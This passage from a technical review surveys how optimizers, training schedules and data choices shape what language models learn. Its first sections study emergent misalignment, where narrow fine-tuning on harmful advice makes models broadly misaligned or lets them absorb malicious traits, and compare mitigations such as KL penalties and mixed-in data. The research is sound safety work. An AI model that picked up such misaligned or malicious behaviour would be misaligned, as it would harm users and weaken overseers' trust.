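Models also reuse existing features in fine-tuning unrelated to misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the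 relative size of the initial weights in different layers affects whether a network reuses its pretrained features and whether it can refine them.

If the general tendency comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the outcome, but the evidence for this is mixed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, so the format or phrasing of the examples must matter as well as their subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining differed in its text about AI, including one with extra material on aligned behavior. All four became misaligned after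 the usual fine-tuning. This is evidence against text about AI being the main source, but stories about human villains could supply the same tendency.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, which allowed complete control over the pretraining data. The researchers varied how often the "misaligned" version of each task appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100%. This frequency affected how far misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning for a harder task, but made little difference for an easy one. Pretraining thus seems to matter most when the behavior is hard to learn from scratch. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in a model pretrained without the misaligned version.

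The simplicity and reuse explanations overlap, because an existing representation would make the general change small. On present evidence, reuse explains more. It accounts for the features that researchers found before fine-tuning, whereas size and rank alone do not predict the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Different training schedules

If the narrow solution lay close to the path of ordinary training, a slightly different path might reach it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which set the step size during training. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

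They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also had the better alignment score. With 24 test questions, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was about 16 points out of 100. With 320 questions on harmful topics, it was only 1.5 points, so most of the first gap was noise. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.84 on the larger set. Changing the schedule therefore did not produce a better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well. However, all these runs used LoRA, and Drake and Eberstadt's results show that training all the weights can lead to a different solution.

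Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tried to predict the damage. They ran the test questions through the model before the narrow fine-tuning, measured its internal activity along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict from that activity the harmlessness score each question would receive after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. Activity from the pretrained model, before any instruction training, predicted the scores about as well.

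This is evidence that representations from pretraining influence where misalignment appears, but weaker evidence about why the model becomes misaligned at all. The activity reflects the topic of a question, and the prediction could succeed just because some topics give a model more opportunity to do harm. The fine-tuned models also did not simply revert to their pretrained behavior. Across the two larger sets of questions, the correlation between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' average harmlessness scores was only about 0.3.

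Another of their measurements helps explain the spread. The more a test question's internal representation overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed it. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn where the new behavior should stop unless the training examples are varied enough to show it.

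### The price of a narrow solution

Kaczér and colleagues compared two ways to supply the missing information. The first was KL regularization, but they computed the divergence on the harmful training examples. In the two-weight model, this penalty depends only on the sum 2g + n, so it weakens both tendencies equally and can't select the narrow one. The second method mixed in ordinary examples from outside the task, equal to 5% of the training data, and used no penalty.

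To choose these examples, the researchers computed the loss on each candidate under an aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones. They kept the candidates that the misaligned models predicted much worse, and left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. The misaligned models came from other domains, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance which harmful data someone will use. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from one run each:

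| Harmful data | Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Medical | KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Medical | 5% outside data | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Legal | None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Legal | KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Legal | 5% outside data | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| Security | None | 26.3% | 16.8% |
| Security | KL penalty | 2.0% | 6.6% |
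| Security | 5% outside data | 1.3% | 18.2% |

The KL penalty reduced both the trained behavior and general misalignment, as the two-weight model predicts, but general misalignment fell much further. This may be because a uniform weakening could move most of the milder cases above the cutoff score of 30. The outside data almost eliminated general misalignment and left the trained behavior intact. A model can therefore learn something close to the narrow solution from a small number of well-chosen examples. Choosing the 5% at random worked less well, leaving 4.4% general misalignment in the medical case.

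A KL penalty can also prevent harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which symbols such as "+" and "×" had swapped meanings. Accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0% to 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model handled poorly. It seems to interfere most when the new task contradicts what the model already does.

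*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this tradeoff at several KL penalty strengths, using a model that picks up malicious behavior from another model's outputs. The strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but it also cut task accuracy from 99.9% to 87.6%. Penalizing only movement along one internal direction cut misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. To use this narrower penalty, someone must first identify the unwanted trait and find its direction.

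Leaving a penalty in place may not be enough either. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained a set of internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for a single pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training, even though the constraint was still active.

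## Changing the bias through the optimizer

Unlike the penalties in the previous section, a different optimizer changes the path the weights take without changing the loss. Two networks trained with different optimizers can therefore start from the same weights, fit the same data perfectly and still rely on different features. Much of the interest in this comes from evidence that the simplicity bias of ordinary training can do harm.

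Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on points with 50 numerical features, each sufficient on its own to tell which of two classes a point belonged to. On the first feature, one class was always positive and the other always negative, so one cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone.

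The trained networks used only the first number. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled that number among the test points, but shuffling all the others changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The same happened with 249 banded features, even though the networks could learn the bands and reached 100% accuracy when the simple number was missing.

One likely reason is that a banded feature has no overall correlation with the class. High and low values both indicate the same class, so their effects on the gradient cancel at first. Gradient descent from small weights begins by following correlations, so the network learns the simple feature first. By the time it could start learning the bands, the simple feature already fits the data and little error is left to learn from.

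The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the least accurate one. In another version of the data, the first number predicted the class of only 95% of the points, while the banded features still predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the first number and scored about 95% on new points. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions. An extensive search over SGD's step size, batch size and other settings did not help.

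Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue. They report similar results with several optimizers, so switching optimizers doesn't automatically remove the problem.

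### Why Adam finds a richer solution

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, for years the default optimizer for language models, also takes account of how large that weight's gradients usually are:

W ← W − η M / √V

Here M is a running average of the gradient and V is a running average of its square, both computed separately for each weight. If a weight's gradient is steady, M/√V is close to +1 or −1, however small the gradient is. Without the running averages, Adam becomes sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

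*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how this changes the solution in a problem with two useful features. One class consists of two clusters of points, and the other has a single cluster. In one simulation, the two clusters are centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the single cluster is at (−0.375, 0). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary does better because a point far above or below the middle probably belongs to the class with two clusters.

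The trained network has one layer of ReLU neurons. One neuron might raise the score of the two-cluster class and have a weight vector 20 degrees above the horizontal. It responds to most data points in both of that class's clusters, so their vertical positions largely cancel in the gradient. By the paper's formula, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster, the horizontal part of the gradient is about nine times as large as the vertical part. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weight vector in a direction only 6 degrees above the horizontal. As the vector turns, the vertical part of the gradient shrinks further, and eventually the neuron's output no longer depends on vertical position.

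Sign gradient descent gives both parts equal weight, so it pushes the same neuron in a direction 45 degrees above the horizontal. Neurons that start out pointing downward move at 45 degrees below it. Neurons that vote for the other class step up and down alternately, which cancels, and they end up horizontal. Adding up the neurons gives these boundaries:

gradient descent: x₁ = 0
sign gradient descent: 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0

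A point at (−0.05, 0.3) is closest to the upper cluster of the two-cluster class. The bent boundary classifies it correctly, but the straight one doesn't.

The main proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and an unusually simple loss function, and covers sign gradient descent rather than Adam. In experiments with Adam itself, an ordinary loss and 5,000 training points, the boundaries had the same shapes. The gain in accuracy on new points from the same distribution was only 0.32 percentage points, or about 0.6 when the clusters were closer together.

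The differences were much larger when a simple feature was spurious:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch, colors swapped in the test | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Digit above vehicle, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Strings with a simple spurious feature and a complex reliable one | 89.6% | 97.9% |

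The vehicle test is a variant of the one that Shah and colleagues used, but the digit matches the vehicle in only 95% of images. The worst group consists of images where the two disagree. Adam's worst-group accuracy of 14.2% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network trained with Adam also mostly followed the digit. But refitting the last layer recovered more information about the vehicle from this network than from the one trained with SGD, so Adam weakened the bias considerably without removing it.

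Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two of which use text. In one of the text benchmarks, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" can serve as a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues note that simplicity bias can improve accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data, so they don't claim that richer features are always preferable.

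### Muon and the order of learning

Adam treats a matrix of weights as a list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the structure of the whole matrix. It keeps a running total G of recent gradients and applies a singular value decomposition:

G = U S Vᵀ

The matrix S contains the singular values, which are the strengths of G in its different directions. Muon replaces each nonzero strength by 1 and makes the update

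W ← W − η U Vᵀ

If the gradient has strengths of 3, 0.5 and 0.01 in three directions, Muon moves the weights equally far in all three. An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and keeps no running total.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare this simplified Muon with gradient descent in two-layer linear networks. Suppose the data contain a pattern of strength s, and let σ be how much of it the network has learned, so that learning is complete when σ = s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and training starts from very small weights, then

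gradient descent: dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)
simplified Muon: σ = min(t², s)

Under gradient descent, the learning time is proportional to 1/s, as in the earlier analysis of linear networks. Under simplified Muon, each of the two layers contributes a factor that grows at a constant rate of 1. Their product is t², which reaches s at time √s. For two patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, the relative learning times are:

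| Strength s | Gradient descent, 1/s | Simplified Muon, √s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Simplified Muon reverses the order in which the network learns the two patterns. (Times are comparable only within a column, because the two optimizers' times are in different units.) Both patterns grow at the same speed under simplified Muon, and the weak one finishes first because it has a smaller value to reach. At time 1, the network has learned all of the weak pattern and a quarter of the strong one. Under gradient descent, if all weights start at 0.001, the network has learned only about 0.01% of the weak pattern when it has learned 99% of the strong one.

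The plateaus also disappear, because simplified Muon scales the tiny gradient near a saddle point up to a full-sized step, which is why it is fast. It also scales up noise. In simulations, a small leftover error in a direction the network had already learned produced another full-sized step, and the weights kept oscillating around the solution.

Dragutinović and colleagues credit the result on linear networks to earlier work and extend it to linear attention, where simplified Muon trains all the heads together instead of one at a time. The earlier work presented the result as an advantage, because an optimizer that ignores a pattern's strength learns rare patterns sooner. In the linear attention case, a simulation with 20 heads and two patterns to learn showed that gradient descent used only as many heads as the task required, while simplified Muon used all 20.

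### A spurious pixel

If Muon learns weak and strong features at the same speed, it should help when the strong feature is spurious and hurt when the weak one is. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with the full version of Muon and a small convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could use either the digit itself or the pixel's position to classify the image. They then tested the network on images with no added pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

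The SGD network relied on the digit's shape for much longer. When shape and pixel disagreed, it ended up following the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had information about both features in their last hidden layer, so they differed in how much weight they gave each feature.

SGD was more accurate than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint. Muon was more accurate when it was bright, because the pixel had become the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. The researchers found a similar reversal when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD, so the advantage that Vasudeva and colleagues found for Adam depends on the data too.

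These comparisons use each network's best accuracy at any point in training. Stopping at that point in practice would require knowing which feature is spurious. However, SGD's preference for the shape remained stable in a run ten times longer.

The experiment also shows that SGD does not always prefer the feature that is simpler by Shah and colleagues' measure. The pixel is simpler by that measure because a linear rule can read it perfectly, while no linear rule can read handwritten digits perfectly. Yet SGD preferred the digits when the pixel was faint. It favored the stronger feature, the one that accounts for more of the variation linked to the label. Strength and simplicity coincided in Shah and colleagues' banded data, where the simplest feature was also the only one with a correlation that gradient descent could pick up at the start.

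### Finding a shared rule

In other tasks, both optimizers fit the training data perfectly and differ only on new combinations. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each kind of input has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must turn each number into a fixed output vector. All inputs pass through one shared hidden layer. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output.

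The SGD network answered all 49 pairings correctly. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, just enough for the four numbers. The network trained with simplified Muon was correct on the 14 pairings it had seen but did poorly on the rest. It had memorized each pairing separately, and its hidden layer used many more directions than the SGD network's.

Under gradient descent, a shared pathway gets updates from every pairing that uses it, rather than from just one. Early growth is exponential, so the shared pathway quickly outgrows those that serve a single pairing. Simplified Muon makes the updates to all pathways equal, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

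*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares the solutions that Adam and Muon reach in a small regression problem with many exact solutions. Adam found the one whose largest single weight was smallest, and Muon found the one whose largest singular value was smallest. By Muon's measure, a matrix with 64 singular values of 1 is no larger than a matrix with one singular value of 1 and the rest 0. Adding directions doesn't increase this measure as long as their singular values don't exceed the largest, which removes one reason for Muon to reach a low-rank solution.

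Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with two layers and two attention heads per layer, to continue sequences that go around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. With a step of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2. The model trained with SGD did almost as well on −2 as on 2, and relied on one head more than the other, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on −2 and used its heads more equally.

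This result is fragile. SGD failed on the unseen step when the researchers switched to the usual loss for language models, added layer normalization, added feed-forward layers or reduced the rank of the heads. Nearly all language models have the first three of these. Adam failed even in the original setup. So the experiment shows that an optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to find such rules in an ordinary language model.

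They tried to repair the failure with Muon by introducing the steps gradually during training and by penalizing large weights more strongly, but neither helped. When they trained with Adam and let the weights start learning one head at a time, the model did much better on the unseen step, although its success varied a lot with the learning rate. This supports the idea that adding heads one at a time helps a model find the shared rule. They couldn't try the same repair with Muon, because its updates involve the whole matrix at once.

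### Muon and Adam in language models

All of these experiments ran in minutes on a single graphics card, and Dragutinović and colleagues say they leave open what Muon does at larger scale. The question matters in practice because Muon is already used to train large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues give DeepSeek-V4 as an example, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

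The realistic alternative to Muon for such models is Adam, because training with SGD at this scale is too unstable. Like Muon, Adam escapes the saddle points that slow gradient descent. In one very simple linear network, sign gradient descent, a simplified form of Adam, follows exactly the same path as simplified Muon. Switching a language model from Adam to Muon may therefore change its bias less than comparisons with SGD suggest.

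In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the two optimizers produce different internal features. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million weights on web text and measured the effective rank of the activity in each layer. This number is 10 if the activity is spread evenly over ten directions, and lower if a few of them dominate. In the smaller model, the effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, which agrees with the prediction that Muon spreads learning over more directions.

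Muon's models, which had richer features, predicted text with typing errors better than Adam's and also did better after fine-tuning on three instruction datasets. However, Ruan and colleagues gave both sets of models the same amount of training, and Muon usually reaches a lower loss than Adam under that condition. A model that predicts clean text better will probably predict misspelled text better too, regardless of its simplicity bias.

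*Nexus* (2026) attributes most of Muon's advantage to its lower pretraining loss. In the paper's tests of models with 3 billion weights, Muon reached a loss of 1.577, compared with 1.606 for AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Average accuracy on later tasks was 39.4% with Muon and 37.1% with AdamW. But the paper's own training method reached accuracy similar to Muon's with almost the same pretraining loss as AdamW, so loss alone doesn't determine accuracy on later tasks. This weakens the paper's attribution, because Muon's gain could also come partly from a different bias. Comparing Muon and AdamW models at equal loss would separate the two explanations.

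The largest of these comparisons is less favorable to Muon. Li and colleagues pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million weights, then did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, instructions and music. For each pretrained model, they measured how well it could learn the new task and how much of its ability to predict ordinary text it lost.

Muon always had the lower loss after pretraining. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better combination of learning and forgetting, but with more data AdamW overtook it. For one mathematics data set, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest, which had 600 million weights. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20, so in the largest models AdamW was already ahead at an ordinary amount of data. The result also held when the researchers chose the pretraining settings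 for the best outcome after fine-tuning instead of the lowest loss.

Li and colleagues say that Ruan and colleagues' results are consistent with theirs because Ruan's models were trained on little data. This is doubtful, since Ruan and colleagues report using at least twice as much data as the rule of thumb recommends, or about 40 tokens per weight. In the 600-million-weight models, AdamW began to do better well before that point. The two studies may still be compatible, because the turning point varies with the fine-tuning data and Ruan and colleagues did not measure forgetting.

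To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues look at the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They define

margin-to-spread ratio = (correct token's score − average of the other scores) / standard deviation of the other scores

If the correct token scores 10 and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. A higher ratio means that the correct token is more likely to keep the highest score when fine-tuning changes the scores. In the language models, Muon produced a higher ratio than AdamW with little data, but a lower one with more data. The researchers also prove a similar trend for a single training step in a simple model that stores facts in one matrix. With many facts, gradient descent produces a higher ratio than simplified Muon, but by at most about 18% in the limit.

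This explanation concerns how firmly a model holds its predictions, not whether it has learned a simple rule. Neither study tested whether Muon makes language models miss shared rules, as it did in the circle task. Dragutinović and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a finding that GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD. A more direct test would be to train language models with both optimizers to the same loss on text that includes artificial tasks, leave some combinations out of the training text, and compare accuracy on the omitted combinations.

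The pretraining optimizer also affects how well later fine-tuning works. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* finds that switching between Adam and Muon for fine-tuning can disrupt what the model has learned, because each optimizer leaves a different structure in the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced this disruption. Li and colleagues found that AdamW-pretrained models consistently did better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon-pretrained models.

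## Changing the bias through the training data

Models trained with gradient descent learn common patterns sooner, so changing the training data can alter what they learn first, even with the same optimizer. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, by Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to language models. The researchers duplicated the math problems that a model learns late, and report relative gains in accuracy of up to 18%. The method is meant to imitate sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a compute-intensive optimizer that they argue generalizes well because it has less simplicity bias.

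### Sharpness-aware minimization

The aim of SAM is to find weights where the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. It minimizes the highest loss that any disturbance of size ρ or less can cause. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too long, so SAM takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

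θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ρ ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves image models. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that its validation loss in language modeling was typically worse than AdamW's throughout training. They attribute this to the network's ability to reduce sharpness just by becoming overconfident. For a choice between two tokens, part of the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one token. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.0099 at p = 99%, even if the favored token is wrong. Language models reduced sharpness mainly in this way, while image models did so roughly equally through overconfidence and through making the network's function smoother, which is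 more useful.

Their variant, Functional-SAM, uses the disturbed weights only to compute how the outputs depend on the weights, and computes the errors in the outputs with the undisturbed weights. Combined with an Adam-like rescaling of the disturbance, it beat AdamW at several model sizes, up to about a billion weights. However, the comparison gave both methods the same number of steps, and each Functional-SAM step takes more computation than an AdamW step.

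Gangavarapu and colleagues used this combination to fine-tune Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. The combination reached a lower validation loss than AdamW but needed about twice the memory and six times the training time, and the run had not finished after six days on four graphics cards. Their theory covers plain SAM, which does worse than AdamW in language modeling, so it doesn't directly explain why the modified version does better.

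### How much more evenly SAM learns

The theory uses the linear attention model from Zhang and colleagues' work, in which one head at a time learns one feature. Let λ be the strength of a feature and v the size of the weights in the head that is learning it. Early in training, the approximate growth rates are

gradient descent: τ dv/dt = λ²v²
SAM: τ dv/dt = λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v

where τ sets the unit of time. The extra term comes from SAM's uphill step. A head has three sets of weights, each of size v, and each set grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. Going uphill means going back toward zero, so a step of total length ρ shrinks each set by ρ/√3. That replaces v² with (v − ρ/√3)², which gives the SAM equation if we drop the small term in ρ². In this approximation, v must start above 2ρ/√3, or it shrinks instead of growing.

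To measure simplicity bias, Gangavarapu and colleagues take the time t_i that the model needs to learn each feature, divide it by the total to get a share p_i, and compute the entropy

−Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is highest when all features take equally long to learn, so a higher value means less simplicity bias by this measure. The paper proves that SAM's entropy is higher than gradient descent's, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference.

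The difference turns out to be tiny. Both terms in the SAM equation contain λ², so if two features grew between the same starting and final sizes, SAM would slow both by the same factor. Only a difference in final size can change the ratio of their learning times. With long prompts, a trained head reaches v = λ^(−1/3). Integrating from a starting size v₀ to this point gives

gradient descent: t = (τ/λ²) (1/v₀ − λ^(1/3))
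SAM: t = (τ/(rλ²)) ln[(1 − rλ^(1/3)) / (1 − r/v₀)], with r = 2ρ/√3

For two features with strengths of 4 and 1, a starting size of 0.01 and r = 0.005, the results in units of τ are:

| Optimizer | Time for strong feature | Time for weak feature | Ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6.15 | 99.0 | 16.10 | 0.2228 |
| SAM | 8.56 | 137.6 | 16.07 | 0.2231 |

Equal times would give an entropy of 0.6931. SAM slows the strong feature by 39.2% and the weak one by 39.0%, so the theorem holds, but the ratio of the times falls by less than 0.2%. Even if r approaches v₀, the ratio can't go below 16, a reduction of 0.6%. The final sizes have little effect because most of the time passes while v is still small. Under gradient descent, the weak feature's weights take 90 of their 99 units of time to reach 0.1.

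The theorem allows timing to stop earlier, at a fixed fraction of the final size. If that fraction is one tenth, SAM still lowers the ratio only slightly, from 17.1 to 16.8. The extra term in the equations slows the learning of every feature, which contradicts the paper's statement that SAM speeds up the learning of complex ones. The paper does derive a speedup in another version of the model, which merges two of the three sets of weights.

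In simulations with 25 runs, the drops in the loss came at more even intervals under SAM, and the median test loss was lower. A change of 0.2% would be too small to see in such loss curves, so the equations can't explain these results.

One possible explanation is that the analysis lets only one head change at a time. If several heads grow together, SAM's uphill step falls mostly on the head with the steepest gradient, which would slow the strong feature more than the weak one. Random starting sizes could also matter more than final sizes. With r = 0.005, a head that starts at 0.006 takes 1.7 times as long as one that starts at 0.01 under gradient descent, but 2.6 times as long under SAM. This wider gap could make learning more or less even, depending on which feature starts larger.

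An earlier result for images does allow two features to grow together. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) studies a small convolutional network learning a fast-learnable and a slow-learnable feature. It proves that at every early step, the network's weights favor the fast feature by a smaller margin under SAM than under gradient descent. It also proves that the slow feature makes up a larger part of SAM's normalized gradient. The second result is better evidence of more even learning, because the smaller margin could just mean that SAM learns everything more slowly.

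### Duplicating what the model learns late

Changing the data has a much larger effect in the same equations. The factor λ² in the growth rate is an average over training examples. Suppose the strong and weak features appear in separate examples. Duplicating the examples with the weak feature doubles its growth rate relative to the strong one's, so the ratio of learning times falls from about 16 to about 8.

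A real data set has no labels for weak and strong features, so Gangavarapu and colleagues use loss to find the examples to duplicate. They trained Pythia-70M, a small "proxy" model, for a third of a pass through MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 math problems with solutions. They recorded the loss on every problem at five points during training and sorted the resulting curves into two clusters. They labeled problems whose loss fell early "easy" and the rest, about 38%, "hard". They then added a second copy of the hard problems to the training set and fine-tuned larger models on it with LoRA.

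The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hard problems duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 37.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

The 18% gain is Gemma's rise of 3.2 percentage points from a low starting level. The other models gained between 1.2 and 1.8 points. Phi-2's 58.0% appears to come from a run that used Phi-2 itself as the proxy, since a separate comparison in the paper lists 58.0% for that run and 57.3% for the run with the small proxy. The small proxy takes less compute, but with it Phi-2 gained only about 0.8 points.

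Duplication also makes training longer, so the researchers duplicated equal numbers of random or easy problems as a control. Random duplicates left Qwen3 at 54.2% and Llama at 28.3%, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and easy duplicates lowered both scores, so the choice of problems matters. The gains are still modest compared with the noise, since repeated runs on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 1.6 points. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks they report.

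Two refinements gave mixed results. The paper recommends clustering whole loss curves instead of using only the last recorded loss, but the last loss alone worked slightly better for Qwen3 and Llama and worse for Phi-2. The researchers also had a language model write new problems to match the solutions of the hard ones. Adding these to the duplicates raised Llama's score from 30.0% to 31.9% but lowered Qwen3's from 55.7% to 55.2%. Only about half of the new problems fell into the hard cluster.

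The researchers did not measure simplicity bias in any of the four language models. They report loss curves for the linear attention model but only accuracy for the language models, so the experiments show that duplicating hard problems helps but don't show whether more even learning is the reason. The duplicates may instead help by giving the models more practice at the kinds of problems the benchmarks test. All four models gained most on NumGLUE, one of the benchmarks whose kind of problem also appears in the fine-tuning data. It accounts for more than half of the total gain for Qwen3 and Phi-2.

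Reduced bias also doesn't easily explain the results with Muon. For the linear attention model, Dragutinović and colleagues derive that simplified Muon learns a feature in time proportional to λ^(−1/3). In the example above, the weak feature would take only 1.6 times as long to learn as the strong one, and the entropy would be about 0.667, close to the maximum. By this measure, Muon has almost no simplicity bias to reduce, yet duplicating hard problems raised Phi-2's accuracy with Muon from 57.2% to 58.0%, about as much as with AdamW and the small proxy. Fine-tuning Phi-2 may be too different from training linear attention for the comparison to hold, but in that case the theory is also a weak explanation of the AdamW results.

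Researchers could test the explanation directly by recording when a language model learns each group of problems, with and without the duplicates, and checking whether models that learn the groups at more similar times are also more accurate.

### Training on brackets before text

Duplication changes the balance between features already in the data. Other researchers try to give a model a particular bias before it sees any ordinary text. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) first trained a GPT-2-sized model on a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by exact rules. They then trained it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and used its performance to judge how much the first stage had helped.

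Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call the first stage "pre-pretraining" and ask which formal languages work best. They expected a useful language to contain dependencies like those of grammar, where one item requires a matching item later, and to be definable in C-RASP, a formal relative of the RASP programming language. Whether a language is definable in C-RASP predicts whether transformers can handle strings longer than those they trained on.

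| Formal language | Example | Definable in C-RASP | Effect on loss for English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Yes | Lower |
| Many kinds, properly nested | ([{}]) | No | Second lowest |
| Many kinds, allowed to cross | ([{])} | Yes | Lowest |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | No | No improvement |

The researchers first trained models with 160 million weights on one of these languages, then for 10,000 steps on web text. Crossing brackets worked best with only 500 steps of pre-pretraining, or about 30 million tokens, and too much pre-pretraining was harmful. Using 500 extra steps of web text instead helped less, and random strings made the final loss worse, so the structure of the brackets matters.

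The ranking only partly supports the hypothesis. Nested brackets of many kinds can't be defined in C-RASP, yet they did better than single brackets, which meet both conditions. This may be because the single-bracket language uses only two symbols, while the other three languages use 128. All four formal languages also improved the models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, including the copying language, which didn't lower the loss.

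Pre-pretraining a billion-weight model on crossing brackets let it reach the baseline's loss with 33% fewer tokens, counting the bracket tokens. The baseline was trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of text, or 1.6 per weight, far below the usual 20 or so. A head start helps most when text is scarce, so the saving could be smaller in a model trained on the usual amount.

Hu and colleagues also identified the attention heads that a model needed for the brackets. These heads were still important for the model's grammar judgments after it was trained on English. This fits Marty and colleagues' untested suggestion that earlier training makes some complex rules easier to learn. Pre-pretraining seems to make rules about matching distant items simpler for that model, without strengthening or weakening a general preference for simplicity.

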